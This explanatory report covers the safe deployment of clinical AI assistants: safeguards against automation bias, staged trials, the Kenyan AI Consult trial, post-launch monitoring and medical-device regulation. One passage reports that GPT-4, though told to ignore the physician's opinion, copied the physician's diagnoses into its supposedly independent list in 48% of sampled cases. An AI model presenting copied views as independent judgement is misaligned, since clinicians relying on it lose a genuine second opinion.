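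*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. The same comparison is a good test for any explanation or citation. A doctor can confirm "Kidney function fell from 70 to 35 since March" with one click if the software links to the results, but checking "The overall picture favours kidney injury" means working through the case again, which a busy doctor won't do.

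### Who answers first

A clinician who has already formed a view should be harder to mislead. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 American physicians work through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4. Some saw the AI's opinion before giving their own, and others gave theirs first. The software could then compare the two opinions and criticise each diagnosis.

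Physicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they answered first, a difference that could be due to chance. The group that answered first had scored 75% without AI. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the group that saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval, 1.1 to 16).

That result favours showing the AI's answer first, but only for an assistant that is usually right. GPT-4 alone scored 87%, so physicians generally gained by following it. The researchers planted no errors, so the trial can't show which order better helps physicians resist bad advice. A hospital might reasonably accept a slightly lower average score if its clinicians caught more of the dangerous errors.

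The order also affected the AI. All three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list in 48% of a sample of cases where the physician answered first, compared with 3% when the AI went first. The software had instructed the model to ignore the physician's opinion, but the model did not always do so. A simple fix is to generate the AI's answer before the model receives the clinician's, and to hide the AI's answer until the clinician has committed to her own.

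Designers call a required step like this a *cognitive forcing function* because it makes the user think before accepting the answer. The evidence is mixed. *AI Watchdog* describes these steps as more reliable than explanations for single decisions, but also cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three such steps failed to reduce the AI's influence on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Who Does What?* cites research in which forcing steps made automation bias worse.

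In the CORA study, physicians had to commit to an answer and then rate every citation before they could revise it. They still gave up their answer in 17 of the 48 cases where they were right at first and CORA was wrong. These two forcing steps may have prevented other mistakes, but they did not reliably stop physicians from abandoning correct answers.

Safeguards also take time. In Everett's trial, cases took an average of 688 seconds when the physician answered first and 631 seconds when the AI did. The 57-second difference could be due to chance, but it grew to 92 seconds after the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions. For a doctor who consults the assistant 20 times a day, answering first would add 19 to 31 minutes. It would make no sense to answer first for routine messages to patients, where an AI draft saves about nine seconds.

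Hospitals should therefore reserve forcing steps for decisions where an error could cause severe harm. For a drafted document, the software could ask the doctor one question before showing the draft, such as "When should this patient restart apixaban?", and compare the answer with the draft. Unlike a citation or an explanation, this could expose an omission. It would fail if the doctor had also forgotten the apixaban. A hospital would need to test it with planted errors before relying on it.

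### Safeguards during an operation

The physicians in these trials read written cases rather than treating patients, so applying the results to an operating room is partly guesswork. Time pressure is a particular concern. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* reports widespread worry that clinicians will rely too much on AI when they are hurried or overloaded. *Cognitive Tunneling in Obstetrics and Gynecology* adds that a clinician who fixates on an AI recommendation may discount signs that contradict it.

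Long explanations are unsuitable during an operation. GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning averaged 189 words, which would take more than a minute to read aloud. A surgeon also can't open citations while operating, so long explanations and citations are better used the day before, when the team plans the operation.

For doses, opening the approved guideline, as in the sample hazard log, is a better safeguard than a coloured light. The light is quick to read, but an orange one would leave an anaesthetist with a doubtful dose and no time to investigate. For other advice, the software could show only high-confidence answers. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) recommends this because clinicians have to verify every suggestion they receive.

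A short forcing step might also work. Before injecting adrenaline into a vein, the anaesthetist could say the dose aloud, and the software could warn her only if the approved guideline gives a different dose for that route. If she said "five hundred micrograms" when the guideline gave fifty, she would hear the warning before injecting. But speech recognition can confuse "fifteen" with "fifty", and an unnecessary alarm during a cardiac arrest could do harm, so the team should try this in simulation first.

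| Safeguard | Evidence | Main failure | Suitable setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy reminder and traffic light | Qazi and colleagues: scores 7.6 points higher, with planted errors | Checking models share the assistant's mistake | Diagnosis and planning, when there is time to investigate |
| Source citations | Chanda and colleagues: 110 answers corrected and 23 spoiled, with no citation-free group | Passage is on topic but doesn't support the answer | Guideline questions and chart summaries, with links to exact sentences |
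| Step-by-step explanation | Spitzer and colleagues: 12.2 points above no AI, but little sign of better error-catching | Convincing argument for a wrong answer | Unhurried decisions where each step is easy to check |
| Clinician answers first | Everett and colleagues: 82%, against 85% with AI first and 75% without AI; no planted errors | Extra time; AI copies the clinician's view if it sees it | High-risk decisions before or after an operation |
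| Automatic checking and rewriting | *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*: genuine errors left in 1.7% of final answers | Missed errors and unnecessary rewrites | Guideline answers, before the clinician sees them |
| Approved guideline opened instead of a generated answer | No clinician trial among these studies; removes the generated dose altogether | Delay, or the wrong page | Emergencies and operations |

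## Trying the assistant in live care and monitoring it afterwards

Most of the safeguards above were tested on written cases, where no patient could be harmed. On a real ward, notes arrive late, shifts change and doctors have many other demands on their attention. A hospital should therefore introduce a high-risk assistant in stages and move to the next stage only when the results justify it.

| Stage | Who sees the output | Needed before moving on | Reasons to stop |
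|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Reviewers only | Rate of serious errors within the limit set for that use; output arrives on time | Output mixes up two patients; a severe error appears that no control in the hazard log would stop |
| Supervised pilot | A few clinicians, with a second person checking what they sign | Clinicians catch enough of the errors; signed documents are at least as safe as before | A serious error reaches a patient; the second checkers can't keep up |
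| Randomised trial | Clinicians chosen by lot | Patients do no worse than an agreed margin allows | An independent board sees more harm in the assistant group |
| Wider use | Everyone trained to use it | Monitoring continues for as long as the assistant runs | Errors in signed documents exceed the limit; the supplier changes the model without a retest |

Before the first stage, the hospital should set the limits and decide who can switch the assistant off and how staff will work without it. Once staff are used to a tool that saves them effort, they will be tempted to explain away a bad result. Low-risk uses can skip stages. For example, letters that give appointment times don't need a randomised trial.

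### The silent trial

In a *silent trial*, the assistant runs on real cases, but the people giving care don't see its output. Reviewers later compare the output with the chart. Unlike a test on old charts, a silent trial gives the assistant only what the record contains at that moment. An old chart may include a blood result that arrived after the patient went home, and an assistant that reads it will write a better discharge letter than it could have written on the day of discharge.

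Real records also expose technical faults. *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* (Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes a GPT-4 tool built on records from five London hospitals. The default content filter blocked some requests because it classified their language as violent, so the team had to change the filter's settings. Notes about stabbings and road accidents on a trauma ward could plausibly trigger such a filter every day.

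A silent trial also creates an ethical problem when the hidden output identifies a danger that staff have missed. For example, it may correctly warn that a patient due for a spinal injection is still taking apixaban. The reviewers can't leave the patient at risk to keep the trial silent. The hospital needs a rule for when they must contact the ward, and someone has to read the riskiest outputs in time to act on them.

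Reviewers should score what clinicians wrote for similar patients alongside the assistant's writing, as in the local error test. Imperial College London did this with 1,294 real hospital stays, half with a summary drafted by GPT-4o-mini and half with the clinician's original. Twelve doctors who routinely write such summaries judged them without knowing which were which. They approved 92% of the model's summaries with only minor changes, compared with 70% of the clinicians'. They also found the model's summaries less likely to contain potentially harmful gaps or inaccuracies, though some contained incorrect information.

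The study compared documents and did not test the assistant in live care. Imperial says the next step is to use it in practice. The comparison is good evidence that the drafts were worth piloting.

A Dutch hospital got the opposite result. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* compared 292 pairs of summaries in April 2025. Both reviewers trusted the physician's version in 95.5% of cases and the model's in 85.3%. They rated the model's versions less complete, more concise and about equally correct.

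The two studies used different standards, so their percentages aren't strictly comparable. Still, the models' results differ by only about 7 points, while the human results differ by about 25. Whether an assistant looks like an improvement may depend mostly on how good the hospital's existing summaries are, so each hospital has to measure its own.

### The supervised pilot

In a supervised pilot, a few clinicians use the assistant's output for real patients, which shows what they do with it in a way a silent trial can't. Stanford's pilot of discharge summaries, published in JAMA Network Open in May 2026, ran for ten weeks on a 24-bed unit with 11 physicians. Each morning they received an email with drafts that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written overnight. The summaries for 219 of the 384 patients discharged (57%) used some of the model's text.

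The safety results are based on the 100 drafts that physicians chose to comment on. They commented on 88 of the 219 drafts they used (40%), but on 12 of the 165 they did not use (7%). If they left some drafts unused because those drafts were poor, the feedback understates how often the model went wrong. Having a second person check every draft would have avoided this problem.

One physician rated a draft as likely to cause moderate harm. According to Stanford University, the draft recorded that the patient had moved from intravenous to oral antibiotics, but left out that the treatment course was complete and that the tablets were meant to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. Independent reviewers later decided that the draft posed no risk. Clinicians can evidently disagree about harm even when they can see the whole case, so a pilot, like the local test, needs a second judge.

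The pilot also shows why a hospital should measure time instead of asking physicians to estimate it. Physicians thought they were saving more than 10 minutes per summary. The record system's logs showed a saving of at most 2.9 minutes, which could have been due to chance.

Average burnout scores fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* reports that burnout rose for two of the ten physicians who answered the survey, and mental load rose for three. The fall in the average is encouraging, since editing a draft may well be less tiring than writing one from scratch. But the pilot had no comparison group, so other changes on the unit could have contributed.

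### The randomised trial in Kenya

To find out whether patients do better with the assistant, one or more hospitals have to compare similar patients treated with and without it. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues describe the largest such test in this report in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, published in Nature Medicine in June 2026. The trial ran in 16 clinics belonging to Penda Health, a private network in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care, treated the patients.

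The assistant, AI Consult, worked inside the clinics' record system. As the officer entered information, the software sent it to GPT-4o, which checked it for problems. The officer then saw a green signal for no concerns, yellow for minor ones or red for a critical one, and could ignore the advice. She usually formed her own view first, because the assistant responded to what she had written.

The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to work with the assistant and 51 to work without it. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and analysed 9,347, excluding those they could not reach and those who had seen more than one officer. Treatment counted as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Staff who didn't know which group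 each patient was in phoned the patients on days 3 and 14, and physicians judged each reported event.

| Outcome | With the assistant | Without it | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Hospital admission or death | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) | 0.77 (0.30 to 1.94) |
| Better rating for diagnosis | Rated from notes | Rated from notes | 1.74 (1.28 to 2.36) |
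| Better rating for completeness of notes | Rated from notes | Rated from notes | 1.68 (1.24 to 2.27) |
| Better rating for treatment plan | Rated from notes | Rated from notes | 1.71 (1.25 to 2.34) |

An odds ratio below 1 in the first two rows favours the assistant, as does a ratio above 1 in the last three. In the first row, the odds ratio favours the assistant even though slightly more patients had a treatment failure with it. This can happen because the ratio adjusts for the clinic and the officer, and the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the assistant group and 401 in the other, while Pipeline had 90 and 585. If patients at clinics like Zimmerman had more failures for reasons unrelated to the assistant, the raw percentages would make the assistant look worse than it was.

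That is the likely explanation, and the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the assistant. But the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average, so the agreement between clinics is weaker evidence than it seems.

The confidence interval runs from 45% lower odds of treatment failure to 8% higher. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. The interval narrowly excludes an effect that large, and it also excludes a large increase. In absolute terms, they estimate between 13 fewer failures and 1 more per 1,000 patients with the assistant.

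The best estimate is that the assistant reduced failures by 5 per 1,000 patients, or about a quarter. The trial was too small to distinguish this reduction from chance, but that doesn't show that the assistant had no effect.

The trial provides much weaker evidence about rare, severe harm. Reviewers attributed none of the 33 hospital admissions and deaths to the assistant, but the interval for those events extends to almost double the odds. Agweyu and colleagues call the assistance safe in their summary, but later caution that the lack of a difference is not evidence of equal safety. The caution is the better guide for a hospital. Detecting a modest effect on such events might require more than 100,000 patients, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

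Physicians also reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice from red alerts. They rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The reviewers considered the officer's choice justified in only 284 cases. Since most of the advice was good, officers in most of the other cases probably failed to follow good advice fully, much as some physicians in the NOHARM trial left out useful recommendations.

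The assistant cost about 4 US cents per patient, and antibiotic costs fell by about 15 cents. Consultations took a median of 11 minutes in both groups.

The results may not apply elsewhere. Penda already audited its officers' work and gave them feedback, which left less room for improvement. The trial excluded patients who needed immediate emergency care, and it used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Officers in the two groups shared clinics and could have passed on what they learned, which would make any effect look smaller. Two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical guidance, but had no role in designing or analysing the trial.

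### How fewer errors can leave outcomes unchanged

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of the same assistant, seemed more positive. It covered 39,849 visits to Penda's clinics and compared those with AI Consult to those without. Independent physicians who read the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when officers had the assistant. Several of the study's authors worked for OpenAI, whose model the assistant used, and others worked for Penda.

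Those interests are a reason for caution, but the later trial also found better diagnoses and treatment plans in the notes. The two results are compatible, mainly because they measured different things.

According to the earlier study, the assistant prevented one treatment error in every 13.9 visits, or about 72 per 1,000. If that was a 13% reduction, physicians must have found treatment errors in more than half of the visits without the assistant. Yet only about 20 patients per 1,000 had a treatment failure in the later trial, so most of the errors can't have led to a treatment failure within two weeks. If the assistant prevents 72 errors and 5 failures per 1,000 visits, it prevents about one failure for every 14 errors it prevents. The comparison is rough because the figures come from two studies, but it shows how a real drop in errors could produce a benefit too small for the trial to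 confirm.

Many of the patients would also have recovered no matter what the officer did. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, told the University of Birmingham that much of primary care deals with conditions that get better by themselves.

Better notes may also make the improvement in care look larger than it was, because physicians who judge care from notes can't fully separate better treatment from better record-keeping. The errors in the earlier study included missing details of the patient's history and missing follow-up plans. An officer might have asked about the history or explained the plan without writing it down, and the assistant would have prompted her to record it. In the trial, officers could also copy the assistant's suggestions into the record.

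Penda also promoted the assistant more actively during the earlier study, and the assistant's effect grew after that campaign began. The trial added no incentives to use it. But even in the earlier study, patients reported little difference. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of the assistant group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a gap that could be due to chance.

A hospital should therefore ask whether a supplier's claim of "fewer errors" is based on notes or on what happened to patients. Better notes are still useful if the next doctor relies on them. Outcomes may be easier to measure in surgery, because complications after major operations are far more common than treatment failures were in these clinics.

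### How to tell whether the assistant is still safe

Few hospitals can run a trial with 9,000 patients, but a hospital that can't train everyone at once can choose at random who gets the assistant first and compare the groups. It can also follow the Kenyan trial's safety arrangements. Researchers had to report serious events to an independent board within 48 hours, and the board reviewed the data after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend suspending the trial.

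After launch, the simplest thing to monitor is the difference between the assistant's raw draft and the version the clinician signs, so the software has to save both. Reviewers can then separate corrections that matter, such as a changed dose, from changes of style. Text the clinician added may reveal omissions by the assistant, but it may also contain information the assistant didn't have. Carenzo and colleagues found that for three of nine test cases, the doctors reviewing the draft needed information from the treating team that wasn't in the notes.

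How much doctors edit the letters is a poor safety measure by itself. In this invented example, doctors edit fewer letters six months after launch, and there are two possible reasons.

| | At launch | Later, if the drafts improved | Later, if doctors checked less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters edited | 320 of 400 | 200 of 400 | 200 of 400 |
| Serious errors in raw drafts | 20 | 6 | 20 |
| Serious errors left in signed letters | 4 | 1 | 12 |

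Only a check against the chart can distinguish the last two columns. The hospital should take a random sample of signed letters, including those that doctors accepted without changes, and have reviewers check both the draft and the final version for errors. This gives the error rate and catch rate for the hazard calculation, now measured in live care. The hospital can also sample extra letters for high-risk patients, such as those on blood thinners, and report those results separately.

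Sampling takes a lot of work. *Automating the quality monitoring of a hospital discharge summary improvement project* reports that clinicians at Salford Royal Hospital in England needed about 8 minutes and 35 seconds to assess one discharge summary. At that speed, 400 summaries would take 57 hours, and a full comparison with the chart could take longer. The Salford project used language models to automate the work, which could let a hospital screen far more summaries. Clinicians would still have to check some of the summaries the model passed, since the model may miss the same errors as the assistant.

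### Retesting after a model update

A supplier can replace the model behind an assistant without changing anything the clinician sees. Carenzo and colleagues warn that such updates need version control, audit and continued monitoring. The hospital's contract should require notice of each change, and the software should record which model version produced each draft.

Before an update goes live, the hospital can rerun the hazard cases from its local test, add new ones and then run the new version silently for a short time. The hospital needs new cases because a supplier that has seen the old ones may have tuned the product to them. If the supplier keeps the previous version available, the hospital can return to it if the new one fails.

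Reddy and colleagues used five recorded primary-care cases to compare 11 AI scribes with 18 human note-takers, as HealthDay's *ACP* (2026) reports. Human notes scored higher in every case. The largest gap was for acute back pain, where human notes scored 43.8 out of 50 and AI notes scored 20.3. Five cases are too few to rank products reliably, but a hospital could retest a scribe by playing the same recordings to each new version and checking whether its notes get worse.

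When a hospital changes products, it needs to do more than a quick retest. Stanford kept using its own tool for six months after the pilot, then switched it off in April 2026 in favour of a similar one from the supplier of its medical records system. The pilot's results apply to the old tool, not the new one. François Grolleau, who helped lead the study, plans to develop a system for evaluating suppliers' products.

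### Why incident reports miss most errors

A *near miss* is an error that someone catches before it harms a patient. Staff should report near misses because they reveal dangerous faults. In the Annie case, the summariser noticed the false diagnoses but then saved the wrong version. If reporting the error had led someone to check the record again, they might have found the false diagnoses before the screening invitation went out.

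But the number of reports will always be much lower than the number of errors. Suppose doctors miss 100 serious errors in the letters they sign over a year. People might later notice 30 of them, realise that the assistant wrote 15 of those and report 3. The incident database would then contain only 3 of the errors, and none of those reports would mention AI if the form had no place to record it.

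Omissions and confidently stated errors are especially likely to go unnoticed, because the letter contains no sign of them. Once a doctor signs a draft, the assistant's mistakes also look like her own.

The Kenyan studies show that reviewing an assistant's advice can find problems that safety reports miss. Korom and colleagues found no case in Penda's safety reports in which the assistant's advice had actively caused harm. When physicians in the later trial examined 1,000 pieces of advice, they judged 42 to be unsafe or inappropriate. Both findings can be true, because officers can reject bad advice and bad advice doesn't always cause harm.

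An increase in reports is also hard to interpret, as it was in the TruDi case. Reports are best used to find new kinds of error for the hazard log, while sampling measures how common those errors are. A button beside each draft would make reporting easier, especially if it automatically attached the draft, the source notes and the model version.

National hazard lists don't measure how often assistants harm patients. ECRI named misuse of AI chatbots the top health technology hazard of 2026, based on its judgement about where hospitals and patients should take care, not on the number of injuries. The warning concerns general chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. TechTarget notes that many are unregulated and that nobody has validated the general versions for health care. The warning is a good reason for a hospital to find out whether its staff use them for clinical questions, but it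 doesn't show how often an assistant built into the hospital's records harms patients, or that such an assistant is safer.

### Loss of skill

Clinicians who rely on an assistant may become worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń and colleagues (2025, cited by Agweyu and colleagues) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, 28.4% of the time before the AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards.

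A drop of 6 percentage points could mean missed growths and later cancers. But the study was observational, so it can't prove that the AI caused the drop. The patients before and after were different, and workload or the way patients were chosen for examination without AI may also have changed. The study covered only a few months before and after, which is too short to show whether the loss lasts.

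The AI also recognised shapes in video and was not a language model. Spotting a growth is a quick visual task, while writing a discharge plan takes memory and reasoning, so the size of the effect could be quite different. The risk is still plausible because a junior doctor who always starts from a draft gets less practice at deciding what a letter must contain.

Clinicians might also learn from using an assistant. Among officers with the assistant in the study by Korom and colleagues, the share of visits that initially triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35%. They may have learned to avoid the mistakes it flagged, but some may instead have learned what to type to avoid the alert. The figure also doesn't show how well they would have done without the assistant.

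A hospital can test whether clinicians are losing the skill of writing discharge letters by having them write a few without the assistant before launch and again every six months or so. If they start leaving out restart dates for blood thinners, the hospital should schedule regular practice without the assistant. Clinicians need that skill when the system goes down, and they use it every day to notice what a draft has left out.

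## Meeting the rules for medical software

Silent trials, retests and regular sampling are good practice for any high-risk assistant, but whether the law requires them depends mainly on what the maker says the assistant is for. American, EU and British law treat software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The maker of a device must show that it is safe, monitor it after sale and report serious incidents. For riskier devices, the maker also needs approval from a regulator or another outside body. Most of these duties don't apply to software that only helps with paperwork, even if it runs on the same language model.

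### The American test for exempt software

In 2016, Congress exempted some decision-support software from the device rules through the 21st Century Cures Act. To qualify, the software must meet all of these conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
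- It lets that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

An assistant that reads surgical video therefore counts as a device. Most assistants for clinicians work on text, so their status often depends on the independent-review condition. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance revised in January, recommends that suppliers explain who should use the software, what information it needs, and how developers built and tested it. It also recommends that the output identify missing or unexpected patient data.

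One of the FDA's examples is software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, and its users have plenty of time to think. The agency still classes it as a device because the clinician can't see which details from the record the software used, whether the training patients resemble her own, or which factors mattered most.

A language-model assistant may have trouble meeting that standard. Clinicians can review its citations, but its explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer. A supplier that rents its model from another company may also know little about the training data.

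The condition concerns what the supplier designed the software to allow, so software can meet it even if clinicians miss its errors, which they often do. The FDA says only that developers may need to do usability testing in some cases. A hospital should ask for the results of any such testing, since a supplier may be selling an exempt assistant without having tested it with clinicians.

### Automation bias and urgent decisions

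The FDA says automation bias increases in urgent situations because the user lacks time to consider other information. It therefore does not accept that a clinician can independently review advice on a critical, time-sensitive decision. For example, it considers software that raises an alarm for sepsis to be a device. The agency plans to enforce the rules against software that predicts death during a lung transplant from near real-time measurements, but not against software that estimates the risk of death 90 days after the transplant.

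The January revision was more lenient about software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options. The FDA will not enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The National Law Review points out that the agency has not explained how it will decide whether only one option is appropriate. A language model can present one option as the only one when a guideline allows several, so a firm answer is not evidence that the software qualifies.

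FDA Commissioner Marty Makary said the revision would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". In *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the law firm Covington saw no fundamental shift. That seems right for surgery, since advice in an emergency still falls under the device rules.

### Has the FDA authorized a language-model device?

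The FDA has cleared at least one product that contains a language model. Clearance means the agency accepts that a device is as safe and effective as a similar one already on the market. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) dates the clearance of UpDoc, which helps adults manage their insulin, to 23 December 2025, based on the agency's public database. The company announced it only in June 2026. The law firm McGuireWoods notes that the claim that it was the first such device is the company's own.

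In UpDoc, the language model talks to the patient, but a fixed algorithm calculates the dose under a plan set by the patient's doctor, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*. UpDoc's clearance is therefore weak evidence that the FDA would accept a dose generated by a language model. It does show that a developer can get a product cleared by not letting the model calculate the dose, where an error would be most dangerous.

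MedTech Dive nevertheless reported in September 2026 that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. It may have left out UpDoc because the app was only just reaching health systems, or because its model does not set the dose.

Two tools that draft reports on chest X-rays received the FDA's "breakthrough" designation in 2026, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The designation helps a developer through the review but does not permit it to sell the product, so a hospital shouldn't treat it as evidence of safety.

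### Approving changes to the model in advance

A device maker normally needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect safety. It can skip that review for planned changes described in a *predetermined change control plan*, which the agency approves along with the device. The plan also explains how the maker will test the changes and what could go wrong.

These plans suit changes that the maker controls. Many assistants run on another company's model, and that company may replace it on its own schedule. A plan can specify a test that any new model must pass, but nobody can predict how a model that doesn't exist yet will fail.

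In August 2026, the FDA asked for advice on such problems in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that changes no rules. One option is to repeat the original tests after each change, as Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* explains. Model developers might also file information about their models directly with the FDA. Filing would not authorize the model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to prove its own product safe (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

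The FDA is also considering an approach inspired by how doctors qualify. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a device would first be tested on medical knowledge, safety and communication. The maker would then confirm the results in realistic conditions, for example with old patient records, a silent trial or a prospective clinical study. If the FDA adopts this approach, makers of regulated assistants would have to produce much of the evidence that hospitals must now gather themselves.

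### The European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation puts software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in class IIa by default. The software moves up to class IIb if those decisions could seriously worsen a patient's health or lead to surgery, and to class III, the highest, if they could cause death or irreversible harm. From class IIa upwards, an independent organisation called a notified body must assess the device before the maker can sell it.

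The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI that it classes as high-risk, which includes AI medical devices that a notified body must assess. Article 14 requires the supplier to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. Article 26 requires the hospital to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Having doctors sign off on the output would probably not be enough if the hospital gave them no time to read it.

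The high-risk duties will apply to medical devices from 2 August 2028. The original date was 2 August 2027, according to a table from the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the EU postponed it through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026. The EU also postponed the duties for a separate list of uses, which includes hiring, credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients, but only to 2 December 2027. The supplier of a triage assistant may therefore have to comply sooner.

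The industry group MedTech Europe (2026) notes that makers of medical AI will have to follow both the AI Act and the device rules. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026) reports that the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to make the device rules the main framework. These duties could therefore change again before 2028.

### The United Kingdom

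On 29 July 2026, the UK regulator, the MHRA, published *Ambient voice technology-enabled products*, which uses nine examples to explain when an AI scribe counts as a medical device. A product is not a device if it only transcribes or summarises a visit, suggests codes for conditions mentioned aloud, or drafts a discharge letter from existing information for a clinician to review. It is a device if it suggests diagnoses or treatments, or orders tests by itself.

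A supplier's advertising can also make its product a medical device. In one example, a scribe only summarises conversations, but its maker claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". The MHRA would regulate this scribe as a device, but not an identical one sold without the claim. A disclaimer doesn't exempt a product from the rules. If the product offers "generated insights" that suggest diagnoses, it is a device even if the supplier warns that the feature does not replace normal methods.

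In England, two NHS standards apply to clinical software whether or not it is a medical device. DCB0129 requires the supplier to manage clinical risks, and DCB0160 requires the hospital to do the same for its own use of the product. Both must appoint a clinical safety officer, keep a hazard log and produce a safety case. The hospital can't just copy the supplier's hazard log, because the supplier doesn't know about local practices, such as one ward writing restart dates for blood thinners on paper.

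NHS England's joint letter to hospital leaders, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), adds expectations for all scribes. Boards should make sure that staff receive training, know how to report incidents and check the output before relying on it. They should also have a way to notice when a new feature could make a scribe a medical device. The letter advises them to secure contract rights to audit the supplier and deal with problems, including when the supplier updates the model.

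### Risk management and hospital guidance

Device makers usually follow ISO 14971, an international standard for managing risk. The maker describes the intended use and foreseeable misuse, then works out how each hazard could lead to harm. It estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and compares the result with limits it set beforehand. It then reduces the risks that are too high, weighs what remains against the benefits, and updates the analysis as evidence from use comes in. The standard does not set the limits, so a hospital should ask the maker what they were.

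The probability of harm has two parts. The first combines the error rate and the share not caught from the earlier hazard calculation, and the second is the share of uncaught errors that cause harm:

**probability of harm = probability of a hazardous situation × probability that the situation causes harm**

In the discharge letter example, the hazardous situation is a patient at home who doesn't know to restart her apixaban. Suppose this happens after 2 in every 1,000 letters, and 1 in 50 of those patients has a stroke as a result. The probability of harm per letter is 0.002 × 0.02, or 1 in 25,000. A hospital that sends 50,000 letters a year would expect two such strokes each year.

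A supplier's estimate of the first probability depends on how many of the model's errors the supplier assumes reviewers will catch. Using the model's error rate alone assumes that they catch none, while assuming that they catch every error puts the probability near zero. The hospital should ask the supplier what it assumed and what evidence supports that assumption.

ISO 14971 also ranks the ways to reduce risk, with safer design first, then protective measures, then warnings and instructions. In the sample hazard log, copying the drug list is safer design, and the required restart date is a protective measure. A supplier that relies mainly on an instruction to "check all AI output" is relying on the weakest kind of control. The MHRA also puts warnings last.

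American hospitals have no direct national equivalent of DCB0160. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, published voluntary guidance. They advise hospitals to set up formal oversight of AI, protect patients' data, check tools for risk and bias, monitor quality, report safety events and train staff. A hospital that follows this advice will have addressed many of the same issues as DCB0160, but it must still decide for itself how much risk is acceptable.

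### One assistant, two purposes

Suppose a supplier sells two versions of an assistant, both built on the same model. One drafts discharge letters after surgery, and the other tells an anaesthetist how much adrenaline to inject for a severe allergic reaction during an operation.

| | Drafts discharge letters | Advises on doses during an operation |
|---|---|---|
| FDA device rules | Probably exempt, if the doctor can check the basis of any recommendation | Apply, because the anaesthetist has no time for independent review |
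| EU device rules | Probably do not apply if it only documents care | Probably class III, because a wrong dose can kill |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Do not apply if the assistant is not a device | Apply from 2 August 2028 |
| MHRA device rules | Do not apply | Apply |
| DCB0129 and DCB0160 in England | Apply | Apply |

The EU entry for discharge letters is less certain than the British one. EU guidance clearly exempts software that only stores, sends or searches data, but a language model also chooses what belongs in the letter. The dosing adviser's device class is harder to predict in Britain, which still uses rules from a 1993 EU directive. The adviser could be in a lower class there than in the EU.

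A small new feature could change the regulatory status of the letter-drafting version. If the chart says "restart apixaban on Friday" and the assistant copies this into the letter, it is documenting a decision. But if the chart gives no date and the assistant suggests Friday, it is recommending treatment, which would make it a medical device in Britain even if the supplier describes the change as just filling in a blank.

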